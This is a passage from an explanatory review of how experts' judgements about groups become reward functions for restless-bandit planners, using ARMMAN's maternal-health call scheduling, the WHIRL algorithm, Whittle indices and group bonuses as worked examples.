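# Learning Reward Functions from Experts' Population-Level Feedback

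## What is population-level feedback, and why do experts give it?

Population-level feedback is a judgement about groups of people, or about everyone a policy serves, rather than about one person or one decision. Researchers use it to set the goals of automated systems that repeatedly allocate a scarce resource, such as donor hearts or phone calls from health workers. Such a system needs a reward function, which scores results so that a computer can search for the decisions with the best score. The people who know what the system should achieve are mostly clinicians, programme managers and patients. Few of them could express that in numbers, but many could say that too few calls go to poor mothers, or that they would accept slightly fewer transplants in return for fewer deaths on the waiting list. The methods in this field turn such remarks into a reward function or some other objective that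 a computer can optimise.

### A calling programme in India

Much of the research grew out of work with ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit for maternal and child health. ARMMAN's *Q4 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) states that its programmes have reached more than 78 million women and children. One of its services, mMitra, sends pregnant women and new mothers short automated voice messages with health advice timed to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of five years of joint work with ARMMAN, reports that about 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the mothers to keep them listening.

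ARMMAN has a few dozen callers for thousands of mothers. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Mumbai in which ARMMAN had 71 calls a week for 2,127 eligible mothers, or one call for every thirty. From April 2022, a system named SAHELI chose which mothers to phone each week, and it had served more than 350,000 mothers when the research project ended in summer 2025. Its simple reward was 1 for each week a mother listened to more than 30 seconds of at least one message, and 0 otherwise.

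Jain and colleagues interviewed ARMMAN's staff and learned that this reward gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. The staff thought this was wrong, because a lower-risk mother usually has other resources and a social network, so it matters less whether she listens. ARMMAN's own risk score runs from 0 to 3, with one point each for little schooling, a low income and not owning a phone. The score measures social disadvantage, but the nonprofit has found that it correlates strongly with later health. In another programme, ARMMAN tracks medical risk directly, and its *Q2 FY 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2025) records 6,694 high-risk pregnancies among 9,069 women who registered in one quarter. A category that includes about three in four women is too broad to determine on its own who should get one of a few dozen calls.

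### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

The model behind the planner explains why the 0-or-1 reward had this effect. Each mother has a *state*, which is whether she listened last week. Each week the planner takes one of two *actions* for her, a call or no call. Her *transition probabilities* are the chances that she moves from one state to the other by the following week, with separate probabilities for weeks with and without a call. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on the states. The *reward* is a number attached to each state, and the *discount* is a number between 0 and 1 by which the planner multiplies a future reward once for each week until it arrives. Jain and colleagues use a discount of 0.99, so a week of listening a year from now counts for about 59% of a week of listening today.

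Nobody knows a mother's transition probabilities in advance, and few mothers have received enough calls for anyone to estimate them. Mate, Madaan and colleagues, who built the original model for ARMMAN, addressed this in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* by grouping mothers with similar listening patterns into 40 clusters and estimating one set of probabilities per cluster.

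A model with many such units and a limit on how many the planner may act on at once is a *restless bandit*. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In the classic version, described in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023), a player chooses which of several arms to pull, and an arm changes only when it is pulled. Gittins and Jones showed that the player then does best by giving each arm a score that depends on that arm alone and pulling the arm with the highest score. In 1988 Peter Whittle extended the problem to arms that also change when they are not pulled. Mothers fit this version because they stop and resume listening whether or not anyone phones them. Each mother is an arm, and the budget is 71 calls a week.

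That one change makes an exact solution infeasible at any realistic size. The budget ties all the arms together, so the planner would have to consider every combination of states. With 2,127 mothers and two states each, there are 2 to the power 2,127 combinations, a number with 641 digits. Whittle instead scored each arm separately. Suppose someone offered the planner a payment for not calling a particular mother this week. The planner would turn down a tiny payment and accept a huge one. The *Whittle index* is the payment at which calling her and taking the money are worth the same. Each week the planner calculates the index for every mother in her current state and calls those with the highest.

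Whittle's rule is a heuristic and can fall short of the best possible policy, but it can match that policy's reward per arm in the limit of large populations. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, let the number of arms and the budget grow in fixed proportion. In the limit, the best policy earns the same reward per arm as one that has to respect the budget only on average, and under some technical conditions Whittle's rule does too. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe the index as a measure of an arm's long-run budget efficiency, which is high for arms that need help to produce reward, but not much help.

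The index has a short formula in the simplest case, where a mother's state next week depends on whether she gets a call but not on her state this week. Write *p* for the chance that she listens next week if someone calls, *q* for the chance if nobody does, *G* and *B* for the rewards of the good (listening) and bad (not listening) states, γ for the discount and *m* for the payment. Let V(good) and V(bad) be the total discounted reward the planner can expect from each state onwards, payments included. For a mother whose present state has reward *r*, the two options are worth

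call: r + γ [p V(good) + (1 − p) V(bad)]

no call: r + m + γ [q V(good) + (1 − q) V(bad)]

Setting them equal and solving for the payment gives

m = γ (p − q) [V(good) − V(bad)]

Because this week's state has no influence on next week's, a mother who starts in the good state and one who starts in the bad state face the same future. Their totals differ only in this week's reward, so V(good) − V(bad) is just G − B, and

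**Whittle index = γ × (p − q) × (G − B)**

The index is the discount times the change a call makes in a mother's chance of listening, times the difference in reward between listening and not listening. In an invented example, a call raises one mother's chance of listening from 0.4 to 0.7 and a second mother's from 0.3 to 0.5. If the reward for both is 1 for listening and 0 for not listening, their indices are 0.297 and 0.198, and the first mother gets the call. If the second is at high risk and the planner raises the reward for her listening from 1 to 2, her index becomes 0.396 and she gets the call instead.

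ARMMAN's difficulty comes from the last factor. With G = 1 and B = 0 for everyone, this factor is the same for every mother, so risk can affect the ranking only through its effect, if any, on how a mother responds to a call. Two mothers in the same cluster and state tie, even if their incomes differ.

The formula also makes it easy to go wrong when writing rewards by hand, because only the difference G − B matters. Adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing. A manager who tries to mark a mother as important by giving her 10 for listening and 9 for not listening gives her the same priority as rewards of 1 and 0 would. Equal rewards, such as the 0.3 and 0.3 that Jain and colleagues tried for low-risk mothers, make the index zero, so the planner assigns no value to calling those mothers. All of this holds without the simplifying assumption. In the general case, adding a constant *c* to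 both rewards raises the value of calling and the value of not calling by the same c/(1 − γ), so the payment that balances them stays the same.

The size of the gap between V(good) and V(bad) does change in the general case. If a mother who has started listening tends to keep listening, a successful call leads to several good weeks instead of one, so her index rises. The reward needed to move a given mother up the list therefore depends on her transition probabilities. No health worker has ever seen these probabilities, which is one reason to ask experts for something other than numbers.

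### Why not ask about individual cases?

When nobody can write down a reward, the standard remedy is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to pursue it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with rewards and looks for a good policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. It adds that the problem is underspecified, since different rewards can account for the same behaviour (adding a constant to the reward is the mildest example). *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) lists uses ranging from robotics and autonomous driving to the study of how animals and people choose.

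A driver produces the needed record of decisions just by driving. At ARMMAN, the existing record came from software with the priorities the staff objected to, so an expert would have had to invent a better one. For 2,127 mothers over ten weeks, that means 21,270 decisions about whether to call, with exactly 71 calls each week and each choice responding to who had listened the week before. Jain and colleagues consider this impossible for a human expert, which seems right.

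Labeling each mother in a sample "call" or "don't call" would be less work for an expert, but the labels wouldn't account for the limited number of calls. Jain and colleagues' data include 597 high-risk mothers, and a conscientious health worker might well mark all of them for a call in a week when only 71 calls are available. It would also be unclear whether she marked a mother because the need was great or because she thought a call would work. These are different factors in the formula above, and the system already estimates one of them from data.

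Another common method, used to train language models and robots, is to show a person two records of behaviour and ask which is better. Suppose the records are two possible ten-week histories of the same mother. Nearly everyone will correctly prefer the one with more listening, but that answer is almost useless because it doesn't show how much a week of her listening should count relative to a week of somebody else's.

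Comparisons between two people, such as whether to give a heart to patient A or patient B, do address that question, and organ allocation has relied on them. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that such comparisons conflate means with ends. A surgeon who picks the sicker patient may be expressing a moral view, or may be guessing that a sickest-first rule will prevent the most deaths, and a simulation can check that guess far better than a surgeon can. They propose that people state what the system should achieve over the long run and that optimisation be used to find the rule. I think the argument is strong when the choice between patients is a means to something else, but weaker for people who care about the decision itself, such as those who believe that whoever has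 waited longest has a claim regardless of the overall results. A list of system-wide results leaves that belief out unless someone adds it.

Goals also change as ARMMAN enters new regions and the population it serves shifts, and service call managers in different Indian states probably want different things. A manager can revise one sentence about groups in a minute, which is much easier than updating several thousand labels that fit last year's priorities.

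### Four forms of feedback

Judgements about groups have reached these systems in four main forms. The most direct is the *directive*, an instruction to move help from one category of people to another. The example that Jain and colleagues work through is to move calls from mothers with risk scores of 0 and 1 to mothers with scores of 2 and 3. The manager who gives it has seen a summary of who received calls over the past ten weeks, broken down by income, education, language and so on, and she is correcting that pattern. She doesn't say how many calls should move or which mothers should gain them. (Their algorithm, WHIRL, fills in those details and then learns rewards from the result.)

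A *target group share* does fix the amount. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) defines two such targets as fairness rules for a selection algorithm. Under proportional parity, a group's chance of selection is proportional to its size. The 597 high-risk mothers in Mumbai are 28% of the 2,127, so they would receive about 20 of the 71 weekly calls. Under equal group probability, the algorithm is equally likely to pick from either group, so the same mothers would receive about 35. Both rules sound fair, but they differ by about 15 calls a week for these mothers.

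The third form is a *choice between outcome profiles*, where a profile lists the results of a whole policy. In one question from the heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues, Option A gained 9.7 years of life per donor heart and Option B gained 10.4. Among patients who received no transplant, 53.5% survived a year on the waiting list under A and 67.4% under B. But A gave transplants to 62.6% of the patients from disadvantaged communities, while B gave them to 57.2%. The question doesn't show individual patients or allocation rules. The participant picks one option or answers that it is too close to call.

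Finally, an expert can state *a priority in ordinary language*. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates ARMMAN's programme, and the only human input is a written command about which group to favour, such as a request to put mothers on the lowest incomes first. A language model then proposes the reward function as computer code. This form of feedback requires the least from the expert, who needs neither a table of past calls nor a target percentage, but it leaves the most to interpretation.

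### Getting help and ending up well

Some of these judgements concern who receives help and others concern who ends up in a good state, and the two can differ greatly. Killian and colleagues illustrate this with a diabetes programme that can send out three blood-sugar monitors each month. One group of patients is good with technology and improves quickly with a monitor. A second group also improves but needs the monitor for roughly twice as long. The third dislikes the technology but is well motivated, and improves with or without a monitor. A planner who maximises total improvement sends the monitors to the first group and neglects the second, while one who gives every group an equal chance of a monitor wastes some on the third. To get all three groups to good health, the planner has to work out what each one needs instead of splitting the monitors equally.

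They also give a small numerical example with two units of help to divide between two groups. With *b* units, the first group achieves a result of 2*b* + 1 and the second achieves 4(*b* + 1).

| Division of the two units | First group's result | Second group's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the second group | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| One to each | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Both to the first group | 5 | 4 | 9 |

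When both groups get equal help, the second group's result is well over twice the first group's. Making the results nearly equal requires giving the second group nothing, which lowers the total by four points. An expert who asks for "equal treatment" could mean either the middle row or the bottom one.

Directives like those ARMMAN's manager gave are about who should get help, which in this case means calls. A target share can refer to either help or results. Behari and colleagues, for example, report what fraction of all the good weeks in a simulation came from each age, education or income group. This is a share of results, so a large group of keen listeners will have a high share even if it receives no calls. Outcome profiles can mix the two. In the heart profiles, survival on the waiting list is a result, while the transplant rate of a disadvantaged group measures who gets the organ. Commands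 in ordinary language are the most ambiguous. "Prioritise low-income mothers" might mean that they should get more of the calls or that more of them should end up listening, and a policy can achieve the first without much of the second if calls do little to change their habits.

### Whose population?

Population-level feedback is feedback about a population, and it can be confused with research in which the population gives the feedback. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a few people's answers predict the spread of answers in a larger group, using 39 crowdworkers in Thailand who answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes. On a five-point scale, a trained predictor needed about 44% fewer respondents than a simple adjusted average to do equally well, but with yes-or-no answers it gained almost nothing. The difficulty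 in that research is combining many people's answers to individual questions. Population-level feedback may come from only one respondent, such as a service call manager, whose single remark about thousands of mothers has to be turned into a number for each mother.

A project can face both problems. Zilberstein and colleagues questioned 26 people about outcome profiles, estimated how much weight each person placed on each outcome, and averaged the weights. This averaging is pooling in the ordinary sense, and it has the usual problems. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) points out that organ allocation has no single definite objective, that surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators often want conflicting things, and that they may not report their real ethical priorities. A hospital that does well on one-year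 survival has a reason to prefer that measure to five-year survival, whether the question is about two patients or the whole country.

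## How does an instruction to shift help between groups become a reward?

A manager's instruction to move calls from lower-risk to higher-risk mothers contains no numbers, but the planner needs at least two for every mother: a reward for listening and a reward for not listening. Jain and colleagues infer these rewards with an algorithm called WHIRL (Whittle inverse reinforcement learning). WHIRL first edits the records of past calls as if the calls had already been shifted the way the manager wants. It then treats the edited records as an expert's work and searches for rewards that would have led the planner to make the same calls.

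### Editing the record

The manager's summary of the past ten weeks of calls covers both fixed characteristics and things that change from week to week, such as whether a mother was listening when she got her call. The manager's directive has a *source* category, which should lose calls, and a *target* category, which should gain them. For each directive, the researchers work with public health staff to code by hand two functions that pick out the mothers in these categories each week.

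An invented example has ten mothers and three calls for the week. The directive is to move calls from mothers with risk scores 0 and 1 to mothers with risk scores 2 and 3. The old policy called mothers 2, 5 and 8.

| Mother | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Listened last week | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
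| Listened next week | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Old record | | call | | | call | | | call | | |
| Edited record | | | | | | | call | call | call | |

The algorithm lists the source mothers who got a call (2 and 5) and the target mothers who didn't (7, 9 and 10). It takes a call from a random mother on the first list, gives it to a mother on the second, and repeats until one list runs out. Here the two calls went to mothers 7 and 9. Mother 8 keeps the call she already had, and the week still has three calls. The algorithm does this for all ten weeks. It can run again from the start to produce other versions of the record, and in some of them mother 10 gets a call.

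Jain and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't quite do this. It defines both lists with the source function, so the second list in the example would be mothers 1, 3, 4 and 6, and calls would only move between low-risk mothers. Their prose defines the second list with the target function, which must be what they meant. The pseudocode also calculates a selection probability by dividing the length of the second list by the length of the first, which gives an impossible 3/2 in the example. The inverse, 2/3, is the chance each of the three waiting mothers has of getting one of the two calls.

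No later line of the pseudocode uses this probability, so its purpose is unclear. According to a footnote, the algorithm doesn't always move every call because of its randomness. This would happen if the algorithm went down the list and gave each waiting mother a call with probability 2/3 until none were left. Both calls would then move 74% of the time. But mother 10, who is last on the list, would get a call only 37% of the time, against 67% for the other two, because the calls sometimes run out before her turn.

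This detail matters for the paper's theorem that the algorithm allocates actions with maximum entropy. Entropy measures how even a probability distribution is, and is highest when every permitted outcome is equally likely. In the example there are three possible pairs of recipients, so each pair should come up a third of the time. According to the proof, if two edited records had different probabilities, the algorithm would have had to favour some choice in some week, and it never does. The proof holds for a version that draws the recipients evenly and moves every call it can. It fails for the version that goes down the list and for the pseudocode as printed, in which the first names on the list always get the calls.

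Even for the right version, the theorem shows only that editing the records adds no preference among the mothers in the target category. It doesn't show that the manager has no such preference, or that the policy WHIRL produces will treat these mothers evenly. Treating mothers with scores of 2 and 3 as interchangeable is a choice, and a manager who asked for calls to go to "2 and 3" may never have considered it.

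The old policy also influences the fitted rewards. Mother 8 gets a call in every version of the edited week, while mothers 7, 9 and 10 each get a call in two-thirds of the versions, so the rewards will tend to favour mother 8. If the old policy picked her because she responds well to calls, the rewards will partly reflect that preference, even though the directive was only about risk.

### Fitting the rewards

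WHIRL starts with a reward of zero for every mother in every state and improves the rewards in small steps. To tell what counts as an improvement, it needs to measure how well a set of rewards explains the edited record. The measure is the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the record if the planner had used those rewards. Its logarithm is a sum over all mothers and weeks:

log-likelihood = Σ [ log P(next state | state, action) + log P(action | states, rewards) ]

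The first term is a transition probability that doesn't depend on the rewards, so WHIRL drops it. That leaves the sum of the second terms, each of which is the log of the chance that the planner would have treated this mother as the record shows.

With all rewards at zero, the ten mothers in the example tie, and each has a 0.3 chance of one of the three calls. The log-likelihood of the edited week is 3 log 0.3 + 7 log 0.7, or −6.11. Suppose a new set of rewards raises the chance to 0.72 for each high-risk mother and lowers it to 0.02 for each low-risk mother, which still makes three calls on average. The log-likelihood is then 3 log 0.72 + log 0.28 + 6 log 0.98, or −2.38, so the new rewards explain the week much better. (Adding up the mothers' separate chances is an approximation, because with a fixed budget one mother's call makes another's less likely.)

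The editing changes who got a call but not who listened, and dropping the transition terms hides this mismatch. In the table, mothers 2 and 5 now start listening again without a call, and mothers 7 and 9 stay silent after getting one. Anyone who estimated the effect of calls from these edited records would conclude that calls don't work on high-risk mothers. WHIRL avoids this error because it uses transition probabilities estimated earlier from the real records.

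Another problem is that the edited record contains only the states that came up under the old policy. The calls are meant to get mothers to listen, so if high-risk mothers had really received the extra calls, more of them would have been listening in later weeks, and the planner would have faced other choices. If a high-risk mother didn't listen once in ten weeks, the record has no example of what the planner should do when she is listening.

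WHIRL also has little data to learn from. It fits two rewards for each of 2,127 mothers, or 4,254 numbers, to 21,270 decisions. Only 710 of those decisions are calls, about one for every three mothers over the ten weeks. Two mothers with the same risk score and listening history can therefore end up with different rewards because of chance in how the algorithm moved the calls. Producing more versions of the edited record averages out this chance variation, but it adds no information about what the manager wants, and many different sets of rewards would fit any number of versions equally well.

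### Finding the direction of improvement

The planner's actual rule is to call the 71 mothers with the highest Whittle index. This rule works poorly for a step-by-step search because raising a mother's reward slightly doesn't change who gets a call unless it moves her into the top 71. WHIRL replaces the rule with a *soft top-k* selection, in which each mother's chance of a call rises smoothly with her index and the chances add up to the budget.

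The method comes from *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2020), which treats selection as a transport problem. Each candidate is a parcel to be sent to one of two bins, "chosen" or "not chosen". The "chosen" bin holds exactly *k* parcels, and sending a parcel to either bin carries a penalty that depends on the candidate's score. The plan with the lowest total penalty puts the top *k* parcels in the "chosen" bin, which is the ordinary rule. The paper then adds a term, weighted by a parameter ε, that favours splitting parcels between the bins. The fraction of a parcel in the "chosen" bin becomes that candidate's chance of selection. For a given ε, the guarantee that the result stays near the ordinary rule is weakest when the scores just above and below the cutoff are almost equal.

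Jain and colleagues got their best results with ε at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (the ordinary rule) to 1 (a completely random choice). Soft selection is justified because the search needs a smooth rule. They also argue that it suits the task because human planners are only boundedly rational, but this argument is weak here, since the randomness in the edited records comes from software and not from a planner's mistakes.

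The effect of a reward on the log-likelihood is then a product of three factors:

d(log-likelihood)/d(reward) = d(log-likelihood)/d(policy) × d(policy)/d(index) × d(index)/d(reward)

The factor for the policy is positive for mothers who have a call in the edited record and negative for the others. Soft selection provides the middle factor. The last factor looks harder to get, because software usually finds a Whittle index by testing one payment after another.

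Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, solved this problem for a different purpose, to train a model that predicts transition probabilities. Once the software has found the index for a given state, it can work out which action is better in every other state. In the given state, the two actions are equally good by definition. For a mother with *M* states, this produces *M* + 1 linear equations with *M* + 1 unknowns: the payment and the value of each state. The rewards appear in these equations only as added constants, so the index is a linear function of the rewards as long as the better action in each state stays the same, and its slope is easy to calculate.

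In the simplest case, where the index is γ(p − q)(G − B), raising the reward *G* for listening by one unit raises the index by γ(p − q), and raising the reward *B* for not listening lowers it by the same amount. The search therefore moves the two rewards by equal amounts in opposite directions, and since both start at zero, they end up as pairs such as 0.4 and −0.4. The same change in reward moves the index less for a mother who responds less to calls. If a call raises one mother's chance of listening by 0.3 and another's by 0.05, the second mother needs a gap between *G* and *B* six times as large to have the same index.

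WHIRL recalculates everything after each step, and in the experiments it converged in 30 rounds. This is practical for thousands of mothers because WHIRL calculates each mother's index separately. Wang and colleagues put the computation per step at N × M^(ω+1) for *N* arms with *M* states each, where ω is about 2.37 and comes from the fastest known way to invert a matrix. (Jain and colleagues give N × M^ω, which differs by a factor of two when there are two states.) A method that treats all the arms as one system has M^N joint states and needs M^(ωN) computation. Leaving constant factors aside, one step for 2,127 mothers with two states each takes about as much computation as one step of the joint method for six mothers.

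### Tests with a known answer

To test the fitting, Jain and colleagues generated random rewards and transition probabilities, ran a soft Whittle policy on them, and used the resulting records as the expert's. They then compared the policy WHIRL learned with the true one by averaging the differences between the two policies' probabilities of choosing each arm. They ran the same test on two established methods, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and MAP-BIRL. The first searches for the reward that explains the records while committing as little as possible to any particular behaviour. The second is a Bayesian method that searches for the most probable reward given the records.

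The comparison used only two arms, three time steps and a budget of one, because the two established methods slow down exponentially as arms are added and were unusable beyond six. Over 64 runs, WHIRL came significantly closer to the true policy than either method as the number of records grew. All three did slightly worse with more than five records, which Jain and colleagues attributed to overfitting, but the drop disappeared with longer records. They then ran WHIRL alone on problems with 50, 100 and 200 arms, ten time steps and a budget of 20. It needed only three records to learn a nearly optimal policy.

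These tests are good evidence for the fitting procedure, but they don't test the editing. The records came from a planner that was maximising some reward, so there was a true reward for WHIRL to find. Edited records don't come from such a planner, and there may be no reward that reproduces them well. The comparison also favoured WHIRL, because the simulated expert chose arms with exactly the soft Whittle rule that WHIRL assumes, while the other two methods assume a different kind of decision-maker. I still expect WHIRL to win at realistic sizes, because the other methods can't run at those sizes.

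### What the manager sees before she approves

ARMMAN's real data have no true reward to compare with WHIRL's results, so the manager reviews the results in a *what-if simulation*. The system simulates the next ten weeks under the old rewards and under the new ones, and shows her how calls and listening would differ between groups. If she approves, the planner should use the new rewards for the same mothers from week 11. If she doesn't, she gives new feedback and the process repeats.

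Jain and colleagues rely on this loop to catch mistaken directives. It lets the manager judge a proposal in the same terms she used to ask for it, without looking at a reward. But the simulation and the fitting use the same estimated transition probabilities for how mothers respond to calls, so if those estimates are wrong, the preview will be wrong too. The loop has also remained a proposal. Verma and colleagues still give SAHELI's reward as 0 or 1 in their history of the project.

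The simulations use data from a 2021 deployment, including 13 features of each mother, such as income, education, language, stage of pregnancy and number of previous children or miscarriages. The full dataset has 7,668 women, but ARMMAN doesn't call those who already listen a lot, which leaves 2,127.

When the directive was to move calls from mothers with risk scores of 0 and 1 to those with scores of 2 and 3, the editing moved most of the low-risk mothers' calls. Averaged over 60 simulation runs, the new rewards then shifted calls significantly towards high-risk mothers, who also listened somewhat more, while low-risk mothers listened less.

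Jain and colleagues also tried four more complicated directives. The table shows the changes for the groups that were supposed to gain, again averaged over 60 runs.

| Directive | Group that should gain | Change in calls | Change in listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at most 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk mothers | High-risk mothers | +18% | +0.3% |
| Move calls from Marathi speakers who listened last week to speakers of other languages who didn't | Speakers of other languages | +16% | +0.4% |
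| Move calls from mothers who respond little to a call to mothers who respond a lot | Mothers who respond a lot | +260% | +11% |
| Move calls from highly educated mothers and those who own their phone to less educated mothers and those who use a relative's phone | Less educated mothers | +25% | +0.4% |
| (same directive) | Mothers who don't own their phone | +54% | +1% |

WHIRL gave every target group more calls, as the managers had directed. It also met the directives' finer conditions. In the language example, speakers of other languages who had listened the previous week didn't lose any calls. Most of the changes in listening are tiny, however, and the smallest could be noise, since the table doesn't show how much the runs varied.

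The effects are so small because there are only 71 calls a week, so an 18% increase for high-risk mothers can't be more than 11 calls. If each of those calls raised a mother's chance of listening by 0.2, about two more of the 597 high-risk mothers would listen the following week. No choice of rewards can do much better with so few calls. The exception in the table is the directive that selected mothers by how strongly they respond to a call, which moved far more calls than the others and directed them to the mothers who respond most.

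### A directive about states

The directives so far were mostly about fixed characteristics, but Jain and colleagues also tested one about recent behaviour. ARMMAN's messages repeat some of their content, so avoiding gaps of several weeks may matter more than how many messages a mother hears. To track these gaps, the researchers used eight possible states for each mother instead of two. Each state has three digits for the last three weeks, oldest first, with 1 for a week she listened and 0 for a week she didn't. A mother in state 000 has heard nothing for three weeks. A mother in state 100 will reach 000 if she misses the next week, and a mother in state 010 will reach it if she misses the next two.

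The directive was to move all calls from states 111, 101, 110, 011 and 001 to states 000, 100 and 010. Writing rewards for this by hand would be difficult, since a reward for one state affects the value of a call in every state that leads to it. In the simulation, WHIRL's rewards moved calls broadly as requested. Fewer mothers were in states 000 and 111, and more were in the states between. The manager wanted this result, since perfect listening wasn't the aim.

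Calls to mothers in state 110 also went up, even though the directive listed it among the states that should lose calls. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is because a mother in state 110 who misses a week moves to 100, a state to avoid under the new rewards. That is plausible, because the index takes future states into account. But the simulation also had more mothers in the states between 000 and 111, including 110, and this alone could have increased the number of calls there. The number of calls per mother in state 110 would settle the question, but the paper reports only the total. In either case, a what-if simulation that breaks down calls by state would let the manager see the unintended increase and decide whether it is acceptable.

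This example has even less data for each reward. With eight states, WHIRL has to fit 17,016 rewards to the same 21,270 decisions, and many mothers will have passed through only a few of the eight states in ten weeks.

### Why simple hand-made rewards left out most high-risk mothers

Jain and colleagues tried the obvious way to carry out the risk directive without learning. They gave every low-risk mother a reward of 0.3 whether or not she listens, and every high-risk mother a reward of 1 for listening and 0 for not listening. In 60 simulated runs, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of getting a call, compared with only 7 under WHIRL's rewards.

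The index formula shows what went wrong. Low-risk mothers have an index of zero, so they no longer compete for calls, as intended. High-risk mothers all have the same reward gap, so the planner ranks them by how they respond to calls and calls the top 71. A high-risk mother has two possible index values, one for each state, and if the higher one is always below the cutoff, she never gets a call. Because the planner uses the same transition probabilities for all the mothers in a cluster, whole clusters can go without calls.

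Whittle's rule has this tendency in general, not just on ARMMAN's data. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) reports a simulation with 100 arms and a budget of 10 in which the rule never chose almost half of the arms in 100 steps. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) points out that the rule can ignore people who would benefit from help simply because others would benefit more.

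WHIRL's rewards avoid this because the edited record spreads calls randomly over the high-risk mothers. To reproduce that record, the search has to give a larger reward gap to mothers who respond weakly, like the mother above who needed a gap six times as large. The manager asked for calls to go to high-risk mothers but didn't specify how to divide them within that group, so the even distribution comes from the editing algorithm's random draw.

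Jain and colleagues call the hand-made result extremely unfair, which is true if the aim is to give every high-risk mother a chance of a call. But the hand-made rewards give the planner 1 point for each week that a high-risk mother listens, and a constant for everyone else, so the planner maximises total listening among high-risk mothers. Whittle's rule usually comes close to the best possible policy, so these rewards should produce about as much listening among high-risk mothers as 71 calls a week can achieve. WHIRL's more even distribution probably produces less, because it sends some calls to mothers who respond weakly. Jain and colleagues don't report how much high-risk mothers listened under the hand-made rewards, so the size of this loss is unknown.

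There are reasons to accept such a loss. Li and Varakantham worry that a person who never gets help may fall into a bad state where help achieves little, which gives the planner even less reason to choose her later. Herlihy and colleagues add that health workers may refuse to follow a system that leaves some of their patients without help, and that patients have little reason to take part in such a system.

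Still, the comparison with one simple set of rewards doesn't show that WHIRL is necessary for an even distribution. In the simplest case, giving each high-risk mother a reward gap proportional to 1/(p − q) makes all their indices equal, so the planner could choose among them at random. Herlihy and colleagues leave the rewards alone and change the selection rule, so that every arm has at least a minimum chance of being chosen at each step. The decision-maker sets that minimum herself. With WHIRL, she would get an even distribution without asking for one, and could object only if she noticed it in the what-if simulation.

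## How does a target share for each group become a reward?

A target share is already a number, so nobody has to edit a record of past calls to find one. A manager who wants half of the calls to go to low-income mothers has set each group's share, but she hasn't said which mothers in each group should get the calls or how to weigh her target against total listening. The methods in this section mostly keep the old reward, which measures listening, and add a bonus that shifts the shares.

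### A bonus for one group

In an invented example, a programme has four calls for eight mothers. The table shows how much a call would raise each mother's chance of listening.

| | First mother | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A planner that maximises the total benefit picks the four largest numbers, which add up to 1.55. Group B gets one call. If the manager wants B to have half of the calls, the change that loses the least benefit is to move the call from the A mother with 0.30 to the B mother with 0.25. The total falls to 1.50.

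If each call to group B earns a bonus, the planner will make this change without a rule about shares. B's second mother ranks above A's third once the bonus exceeds 0.05, but B's third ranks above A's second only when it exceeds 0.25.

| Bonus for each call to group B | Calls to A | Calls to B | Total benefit, not counting the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
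| 0.25 to 0.45 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Above 0.45 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |

The lower end of each range is the benefit lost by moving one more call to B. Any bonus within a range leads to the same calls, so the target share doesn't determine a single reward.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this result for decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. If a court must detain the same proportion of each racial group, the best rule uses a separate risk cutoff for each group, because the court does best by detaining the highest-risk people in each group until it reaches the required number. A bonus has the same effect as separate cutoffs. With a bonus of 0.1 for B mothers, the planner in the example calls A mothers with a benefit above about 0.32 and B mothers with a benefit above about 0.22. Without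 the constraint, a single cutoff for everyone is best, so a target that changes the decisions gives a worse result on the original objective.

### Searching for the right bonus

A real programme has thousands of mothers whose situations change every week, so nobody can read the bonus off a table. Software can find it with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number that turns a constraint into part of the objective. If group B must get at least two calls, the planner maximises

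total benefit + λ × (calls to B − 2)

The multiplier λ adds the same amount for every call to B, so it is the bonus. The software starts with λ at zero, raises it when B gets too few calls and lowers it when B gets too many. If the software changes λ by 0.1 for each missing or extra call, λ reaches 0.1 after one round, B gets two calls, and the search ends. If it changes λ by 0.3 per call instead, B gets three calls in the next round, λ returns to zero, and B gets one call again. B averages two calls over these alternating rounds, but the total benefit averages 1.40 instead of 1.50.

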